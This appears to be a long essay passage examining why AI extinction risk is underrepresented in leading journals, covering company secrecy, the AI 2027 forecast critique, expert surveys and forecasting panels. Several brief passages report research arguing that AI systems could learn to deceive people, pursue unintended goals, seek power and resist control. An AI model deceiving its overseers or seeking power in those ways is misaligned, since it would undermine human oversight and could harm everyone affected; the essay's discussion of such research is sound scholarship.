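Company secrecy matters more in AI because the companies have the most advanced systems and outside researchers often cannot repeat their experiments. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. That December, *Wired* reported claims that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy.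 OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

Outside evaluators could make up for some of this secrecy. Suppose a company lets an evaluator examine its internal data on how fast its AI research is accelerating. The company redacts the most informative evidence before publication, saying it could help other developers move faster, but the evaluator still publishes its conclusion.

That reason could describe an information hazard, if faster AI development is dangerous, but keeping the evidence from competitors would also protect the company's business. Readers could not tell from the explanation which motive mattered more. They would still know that evidence was missing and what an outside organisation concluded after seeing it. Someone who searches journals for papers that a company never released would know neither.

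### Secrecy or lack of interest?

An observer who suspects that researchers are withholding papers can look for other signs.

| What to check | If researchers have lost interest | If they are withholding papers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers on the subject | Dwindle over several years | Stop within months |
| Leading authors | Publish on other subjects | May stop publishing altogether |
| Laboratories outside the agreement | Often lose interest too | May continue to publish |
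| Funding and recruitment | Usually fall | Hold steady or grow |

Fission fits the right-hand column well. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their fission work, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued to publish. None of these signs would have revealed the discussions about mirror life, so the lack of such signs does not rule out deliberate silence, especially by a small group for a short time.

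Secrecy becomes harder as more people have to cooperate. If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 36%. With 100 laboratories, it is less than 1%. Szilard's plan failed after one important team refused. Breit succeeded partly because a single editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important American physics papers. AI researchers can post preprints without asking a journal, so a similar committee of editors could not keep their warnings hidden. Employers can still restrict what their staff publish.

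Many AI researchers discuss extinction openly, so a general agreement to hide their worry is unlikely to explain a shortage of risk papers. It is much more plausible that companies are hiding evidence about particular systems or about the speed of their research.

Claims of secrecy can become impossible to disprove. Someone might take alarming papers as proof that experts are worried, and a lack of papers as proof that they are hiding their worry. Probability theory does not allow both. If B is again the hypothesis that experts believe in the danger and Z is the finding of no risk papers, then

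P(B) = P(B | Z) × P(Z) + P(B | not Z) × P(not Z)

The probability that experts are secretly alarmed, as estimated before a search for risk papers, is a weighted average of the probabilities after the two possible results. If one is higher than the starting probability, the other must be lower. Suppose an observer starts at 30% and thinks there is an even chance of finding no risk papers. If finding none would raise the estimate to 50%, finding some must lower it to 10%. An observer who would not lower the estimate after finding risk papers cannot treat finding none as evidence of secret alarm.

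Beria's response to the British report shows that a suspicious person can treat good evidence as a reason for doubt. According to Holloway, he thought the information from his spies in Britain was too good and might be a trap, though poor information presumably would not have convinced him either.

A claim of secrecy is easier to test if the person making it says what evidence should eventually become public. The American government published Smyth's account of the atomic project in August 1945, and in 1946 the *Physical Review* printed some of the papers withheld in 1940. Someone who thinks AI companies are hiding evidence of a danger might likewise expect former employees to describe it, or documents to emerge in court. The claim becomes less likely the longer neither happens.

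## Is AI risk missing from top journals because its arguments are weak?

A danger may be missing from the top journals because nobody has made a good enough case for it. Cowen made a similar complaint, that nobody had turned the case for AI risk into a refereed model. Whether weak arguments explain the gap depends partly on which papers are missing.

### What have journals published?

In August 2020, McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases for journal articles on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI with human-level intelligence or above (*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, 2021). The search returned 136 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant articles and following up references, they had 16 articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two examined existing laws and risk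 standards, and one was a survey. Many appeared in specialist journals such as *AI & Society* and *Minds and Machines*.

Cowen said in 2023 that nobody had done a single model, which was not literally true. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. In their diagram, an AI becomes far more intelligent than people, attempts to contain it fail, and its goals turn out to be unsafe. Another article modelled the race to build AGI as a contest in which every competitor expends resources, whether or not it wins.

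Neither article was in a leading journal, so Cowen was right about that part. McLean and colleagues also found a weakness in the arguments. Most of the articles discussed a generic AGI without specifying its capabilities, goals or tasks, and standard methods of risk assessment need at least some of that information.

The most selective journals have since published more on the subject, but much of it is commentary. In an April 2024 policy forum in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable AI agents that plan far ahead, because no test could safely establish what such agents would do. In another a month later, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others warned that unchecked AI progress could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. *Nature* had told readers in its 2023 editorial to stop talking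 about doomsday. Someone who read only one of these journals would have got a misleading idea of what scientists think.

In a 2024 research article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Chad Jones models a society deciding how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries some chance of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, faster growth doesn't justify even a small risk of extinction.

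Jones assumes a level of risk without arguing that it is realistic, so his article is not strictly a risk paper. But it shows that a selective economics journal would publish a model of extinction by AI. That makes it harder to blame the topic alone for Growiec and Prettner's many rejections.

### Most of the research is at conferences

Journal counts also miss the conferences where computer scientists publish most of their work. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, preprints, books and commentary, and acknowledged that some of these might be relevant.

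In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290).

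Results vary with the definition used. Bengio and his co-authors cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by keyword and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. By either method, safety is no longer a rare subject at top AI conferences.

Few of these are risk papers, though. Silva found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, so researchers were mostly measuring how models behave. For example, they might test whether a new training method makes a chatbot harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions, without needing to argue that the instructions could cause a catastrophe.

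Many safety papers have nothing to do with catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, which they found mainly through two scholarly indexes in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a system less accurate. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly. They wanted to show that AI safety is a broad field that continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and software. An observer therefore can't treat every safety paper as a sign of worry about extinction.

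A few conference papers do argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. At the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, Richard Ngo and colleagues argued that AI trained with current methods could learn to deceive people, pursue goals its developers never intended and seek power to achieve them. Such papers are a small part of the safety literature. But researchers who study how to detect a deceptive AI usually assume that deception would be dangerous, so their papers are also evidence of what the field believes. That evidence is not very strong, since some researchers may study deception because it is interesting or well funded.

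So AI safety is well represented in computer science, but research that uses evidence to argue for a particular probability of catastrophe is scarce, especially in journals. Cowen was asking for such research, and he found support for his view in a dispute over a forecast.

### The time horizon that reached infinity

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, released *AI 2027* on its own website in April 2025. The scenario came with appendices and code, including a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks.

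In June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through that forecast's roughly 300 lines of code and published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Much of it concerns the "time horizon", a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at regular intervals.

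The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about the same to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On their central estimates the time horizon started at 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second about 4 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

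The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Months needed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43 | 134,000 working years |

The AI's starting time horizon hardly affects the result. If it had been 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the same curve would have reached 131 working years only about five months later. When a Reddit user made this change in the real code, which also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

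AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends this curve on the grounds that the time horizon compares AI with people. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling could never reach. The group also expects long tasks to have more skills in common than short ones, so an AI that could manage a 1,000-year project would need to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one. It concedes that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, but thinks it should have given the faster curve more weight.

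The data could not settle this disagreement about an assumption, because METR had only 11 data points at the time. When titotal fitted a different accelerating curve to them, the new curve matched about as well, but it predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, while the forecasters' type of curve predicted an infinite one. The AI Futures Project agreed that people could draw many different lines through the data.

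The second problem was a mistake. The forecasters assumed in their model that AI tools would speed up AI research, and one of them thought that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster. But when titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. The forecasters had set the right value for the present without noticing that their formula kept lowering it for earlier years. The AI Futures Project accepted that this was a bug and found that fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

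A third complaint was about a curve the forecasters had fitted to AI systems' scores on a set of research tasks. Their write-up presented the curve as a step in their preferred method, but the simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the dates in a table, but still said the write-up was misleading. The forecasters agreed that they should have explained it better.

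They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems the two critics had found, along with a few smaller changes, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Would referees have found the errors?

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, Cowen called the episode a "vindication" of his demand for peer review and formal modelling. The episode supports peer review only if referees would probably have caught some of the errors, though he didn't say outright that they would have.

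Referees might well have caught the problem with the curve. The write-up described the curve in words and contained almost no equations. A referee could have asked for the formula, and anyone who wrote it down would have seen that it reached infinity at a fixed date. The forecasters might have kept the curve, but they would have had to defend it to the referee before a million people saw the results.

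The bug was harder to find because someone had to run the code backwards and compare the result with a remark in an appendix. The AI Futures Project said hundreds of people, including Bengio, had reviewed *AI 2027* before its release, though some saw only parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had also experimented with the code. That person distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed several other problems.

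Experiments on peer review suggest that referees miss many errors even in papers with no code to run. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that medical referees found, on average, about three of the nine major errors the researchers had inserted into each paper. If two referees each have an independent one in three chance of noticing an error, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them will. Referees who never open the code would have little chance of finding a bug in it.

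In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight (2025) thinks peer review can make errors harder to find, because authors who want to get past referees have a reason to hide a paper's limitations and write in dense academic language. They also often don't answer readers' questions after publication. The AI 2027 forecasters, by contrast, published their code, answered questions from their critic titotal and checked a draft of the critique for mistakes. Dynomight exaggerates the faults of journals and offers no data, but describes the exchange with titotal fairly. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get a thoughtful critique like this is to post a wrong answer at length and then listen.

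A reader replied to dynomight that machine learning already works much like this, and that public criticism concentrates on a few famous works. Peer review forces at least some experts to read obscure papers too, which is a strong point in Cowen's favour. A physicist spent weeks of spare time on *AI 2027* because it kept spreading, but most models of AI risk will never attract a critic like that. One example is Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, which inspired many of the choices in *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, some of the model's key estimates were so far off that correcting them moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

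Open criticism also came after the forecast had reached its audience, and Cowen wanted the checking done first. Critics did find problems within two months, though, and journal referees might have taken longer.

### How the forecast has changed

Checking a forecast before publication takes time, and AI Futures Project's forecasts changed quickly. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was an even chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything.

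| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his move in July 2025 partly to corrections to the model. Events also seemed to support later dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which they later revised to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including the dispute over the accelerating curve. They had begun to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

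Then the forecast dates moved sharply earlier. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%.

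The original model was therefore faulty, but its dates may still turn out to be nearly right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many of the people discussing the new forecast remain sceptical. If the forecast is correct, referees who had insisted on the corrections in 2025 would have improved the reasoning but made the prediction worse. So the quality of one model is weak evidence about the world. Fixing bugs is still worthwhile, because a model that is right by luck gives people no reason to trust it next time.

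Publication speed also matters. Growiec and Prettner's paper took about a year to get from preprint to journal. If the *AI 2027* forecast had taken as long, it would have appeared after its authors had abandoned the original dates. Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned readers that the modelling might contain errors. Conference review would have taken about three months, a large part of the time they think remains.

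More fundamentally, this dispute is a poor basis for judging the case for AI risk, because titotal's critique deals only with when AI might become able to do researchers' coding, not with whether such an AI would be dangerous. Someone could accept all of titotal's criticisms and still expect a catastrophe in 2040, or reject them all and expect superhuman AI to be harmless.

### Is the argument for danger itself weak?

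Other well-known models outside the journals are also about timing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Davidson's model estimates how quickly AI would go from doing a small share of economic tasks to doing all of them. Neither calculates the chance that people would lose control of AI.

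Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, which one of Cowen's commenters had recommended, comes closer to what Cowen asked for. It divides the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans strategically and has advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
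| Building it safely is much harder than building an attractive but unsafe version | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They go on to take power from nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A critic can see every assumption and change it, as Cowen wanted. But the result is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen, and no experiment can show which set is best. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result to 1.6%, and raising each by ten (the last only to 100%) increases it to 13%.

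Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review his report, and he posted their reviews online. This resembles Cowen's suggestion that authors publish papers with the referees' reports, though a journal would have chosen the referees independently. The reviewers' estimates of the risk ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%. They had read the same argument, and their disagreements were mostly about the probabilities, so careful review showed how uncertain the estimates were but did little to reduce that uncertainty.

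Published rebuttals tell us more about whether the arguments are weak than missing papers do, because they identify which step fails. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single bottleneck, such as the time needed to build hardware or run experiments, can hold back the whole process. METR's finding of AI-driven acceleration counts against a strong version of this objection, but a doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that the process will continue without a bottleneck.

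Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in the philosophy journal *Ratio* in 2022. They think the usual argument relies on two meanings of intelligence. An AI needs a broad kind of intelligence to outwit humanity, but only an AI with a narrow kind, limited to finding the means to a given end, would pursue a foolish goal without questioning it. Defenders of the argument can reply that an AI may be able to question its goals and still not want to change them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accepted in *AI & Society* in 2023 that some kinds of AI could be very dangerous, but argued that agents built on language models are safer because these agents keep their goals and plans in ordinary words that people can read. Their argument depends on the assumption that an AI acts on the plans it writes down.

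These articles show that some philosophers have considered the danger and found the arguments for it weak. But the same part of the literature also contains risk papers, such as Leonard Dung's argument in *AI & Society* that AI could disempower humanity in the near term. In the earlier invented example, the observer started with a 50% chance of expert belief. Finding rebuttals but no risk papers lowered that to 11%, whereas finding both raises it to about 62%, which is close to the starting point. The most likely explanation for finding both is that experts disagree, as they do about nuclear winter.

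The rebuttals also make it hard to claim that the arguments are too weak to discuss. Editors and referees at selective philosophy journals thought the arguments worth answering at length. Experts sometimes answer absurd claims to calm the public, as physicists did over particle accelerators, but none of these three articles seems written for that purpose. Each accepts part of the case for danger, or at least takes it seriously enough to look for the step that fails.

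### Which gaps can weak arguments explain?

Weak arguments are a good explanation for the lack of research articles that defend a specific probability of extinction. Carlsmith's estimate rests on judgement at every step, so a referee could reasonably ask for evidence, as Growiec and Prettner's referee did, and nobody could provide it. The same objection applies equally to a paper that tried to prove the risk was one in a million, and such papers are scarce too.

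Weak arguments are a poor explanation for the small number of journal articles on AI safety in general, because computer scientists publish most of their work elsewhere whatever the subject. No journal rejected *AI 2027* for its faults, since its authors released it themselves. The errors titotal found in June would have justified a rejection, but they can't be why the authors chose a website in April.

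The growth of safety research at conferences also suggests that weak arguments were not what had kept it out. Most of the main arguments were in print by 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, yet by Silva's count safety papers were still only 0.5% of the total in 2020. Their share rose as language models improved and researchers could test them for deception or resistance to control. Money and public attention increased at the same time, so better experiments may not be the whole explanation. But the heavy use of automated metrics suggests that many researchers had held off until there was something they could measure.

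Journals don't reliably keep weak arguments out. In 1971, *Science* published a mistaken forecast of an ice age, and *The Lancet* later published Wakefield's report on the MMR vaccine. Both papers presented data or calculations in a form the journals were used to printing. An argument about a future AI lacks this advantage, even if its reasoning is better.

To judge whether weak arguments explain a paper's absence from top journals, an observer can ask what would make the paper publishable. If it had the bug in the *AI 2027* model, researchers could fix the bug in a day. A paper that estimates the chance of extinction would need observations of how AI far more capable than people behaves, which researchers could collect only after someone had built such AI.

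## What do experts say about AI risk when they are asked?

Researchers can say what they expect from future AI without the model or data a referee would require. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

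The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. According to DailyAI, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

That same year, Cowen's acquaintances could not name one refereed model of AI catastrophe. An observer who concluded from this that AI researchers dismissed the danger would have been wrong about at least half of those who replied, if giving extinction a 5% chance counts as taking the danger seriously. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, years before safety papers became common at AI conferences.

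### Who replied?

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. If everyone who didn't take part would have put it below 5%, the share among all those invited would be only about 8%. Such a difference between the two groups is unlikely, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so people had little reason to reply or refuse based on their views about extinction.

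AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the subject, which is too few to have produced the result.

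Some researchers did refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many were written from an existential-risk perspective. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that such objections might explain about 10% of the refusals. If everyone who refused for that reason would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

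Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used an adapted version of the same question. Before the discussion began, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different, but most of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

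### How much does the wording matter?

AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

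Respondents to the same survey were even less consistent about timing. Collectively, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the 5% shouldn't be treated as a precise measurement.

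It is also unclear what people mean by 5%. Someone unused to probabilities may choose it to mean "unlikely", and might as readily have chosen one in a thousand. AI Impacts treats the answers as rough estimates. Its main defense of them is that the survey shows some people working in AI are worried about extinction, when people used to assume nobody was.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and received 4,260 usable responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but usable responses came from only 4.3% of those invited. This is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, though its answers are now more than two years old.

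The survey's best-known question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote 3,718 answers in their own words, and the researchers sorted them into about fifty categories.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
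| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

With so many categories, even the most common worry got only 11%. The low figure for existential risk also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. The last four together come to as much as 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. However, an answer could count in more than one category, and some worries about control concern today's systems.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. It is good evidence of researchers' priorities, and other answers in the survey are consistent with it. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. But the survey did not ask how likely extinction was, so it cannot show that researchers rule it out.

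Each team criticises the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that the London team had a much lower response rate and reported no efforts to reduce or measure the bias this might cause. Both criticisms have some force. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence of whether ordinary AI researchers think extinction is possible, and the London survey is better evidence of how much they think about it.

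Opinion may have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% wanted slower progress and a similar share wanted it faster, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. But respondents in 2023 were asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, not whether to stop development. Researchers might also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks.

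### Do experts know what their colleagues think?

Without a survey, an outsider who asks a few researchers what their field believes can be badly misled. In the early summer of 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers, asking whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did.

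These researchers read the same papers and attended the same conferences as the people they were guessing about. Michael and colleagues suspected that a few prominent voices had misled them about what their peers believed. The 480 respondents included roughly 5% of the active researchers the survey targeted, so part of the gap may reflect who replied, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

The survey also asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some of those who disagreed said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison. The survey took place several months before the release of ChatGPT, in a field whose journals contained almost nothing on the subject.

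People who build AI may not be experts on whether it could escape human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Most arguments that AI could be dangerous rely heavily on this idea. Respondents who knew least about such concepts were the least worried.

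Learning the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have looked for the arguments. The survey cannot show which happened, and Pestel and Oswald's survey of economists left the same doubt about climate change. If learning the arguments causes worry, a survey of the whole field understates what its members would think after studying the question, but if worried people seek out the arguments, a survey of safety specialists overstates it. To find out, someone would have to teach the arguments to randomly chosen researchers.

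### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tries to get more careful answers by asking the same people repeatedly about precisely defined events. Its panels usually include superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead.

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. By 2025 the institute could check the short-term forecasts, and it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July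 2025. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others, so their records do not show whose long-term estimate to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry every month. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

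| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while members of the public gave 35%.

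An observer would need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is to turn the table into a single estimate of the risk. The panelists were asked to predict what share of the panel would judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Their answer was 23%, which the panel's first report appeared to present as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer even if they thought rapid progress unlikely. The comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, show that the institute corrected the wording after objections from readers, including titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* forecast.

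A median also does not show how unsure the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts, and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts therefore differ considerably from one expert to another, and each expert usually considers a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The panel's short-term record is mixed so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a benchmark on which experts expected AI to score 14% in 2026. AI scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that over nine months the experts had raised their expectations of how much AI would affect society by 2040.

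Panel members who agree to forecast AI every month may be more interested in it, and perhaps more impressed by it, than their colleagues. But they do not seem to be simply alarmists, since they also predicted that the same kind of rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

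### What economists expect

Growiec had no survey to support his warning that journals misrepresent what economists think about AI. The institute and several universities have since asked economists directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 experienced forecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the economists expected AI to make growth only somewhat faster.

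So the journals may have given a roughly accurate impression of what the typical economist believes, but a poor one of the minority who expect much more growth. The survey is weaker evidence of what economists believe about extinction. An economist who expects little extra growth from AI probably doubts that it will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity, but the second belief does not strictly follow from the first, because an AI could cause a disaster before it had much effect on the economy.

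Economists disagree even about AI's nearer-term effects. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists from about June 2026. Half thought AI would cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Because the group was so small, one changed answer would shift a result by more than six percentage points.

### Why signatures do not give a proportion

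"We Must Act Now", the economists' statement of July 2026, says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful, so someone who gives this a 5% chance can sign it as honestly as someone who gives it 90%.

One signatory, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, shows how wide that range is. Growiec contrasted his own scenarios with Acemoglu's forecast of very small productivity gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab quotes Acemoglu as happy to join the call to redirect AI to benefit workers. By signing, he expressed a view about policy, and there is no indication that he has abandoned his forecast.

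Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 endorsements, but the number of people who considered signing is unknown. Suppose 1,800 of a profession's 20,000 members sign a text. Support is 9% if all 20,000 considered it, but 90% among those who considered it if only 2,000 did. People who do not sign may disagree, dislike petitions or never have seen the text. The signatories may also have interests of their own. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that they include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

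*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), another statement from the same month, is more relevant to the danger discussed here. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. Some of them have seen unpublished evidence at their companies, which makes their worry more informative than an outsider's.

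Even here, people signed for different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Laura Weidinger began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". In May 2023, many leading AI scientists had signed a one-sentence statement that did mention extinction and called for the world to make reducing the risk a priority. It gave no probability either, and someone who thought the risk was 1% could reasonably have supported it.

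### What an official assessment can add

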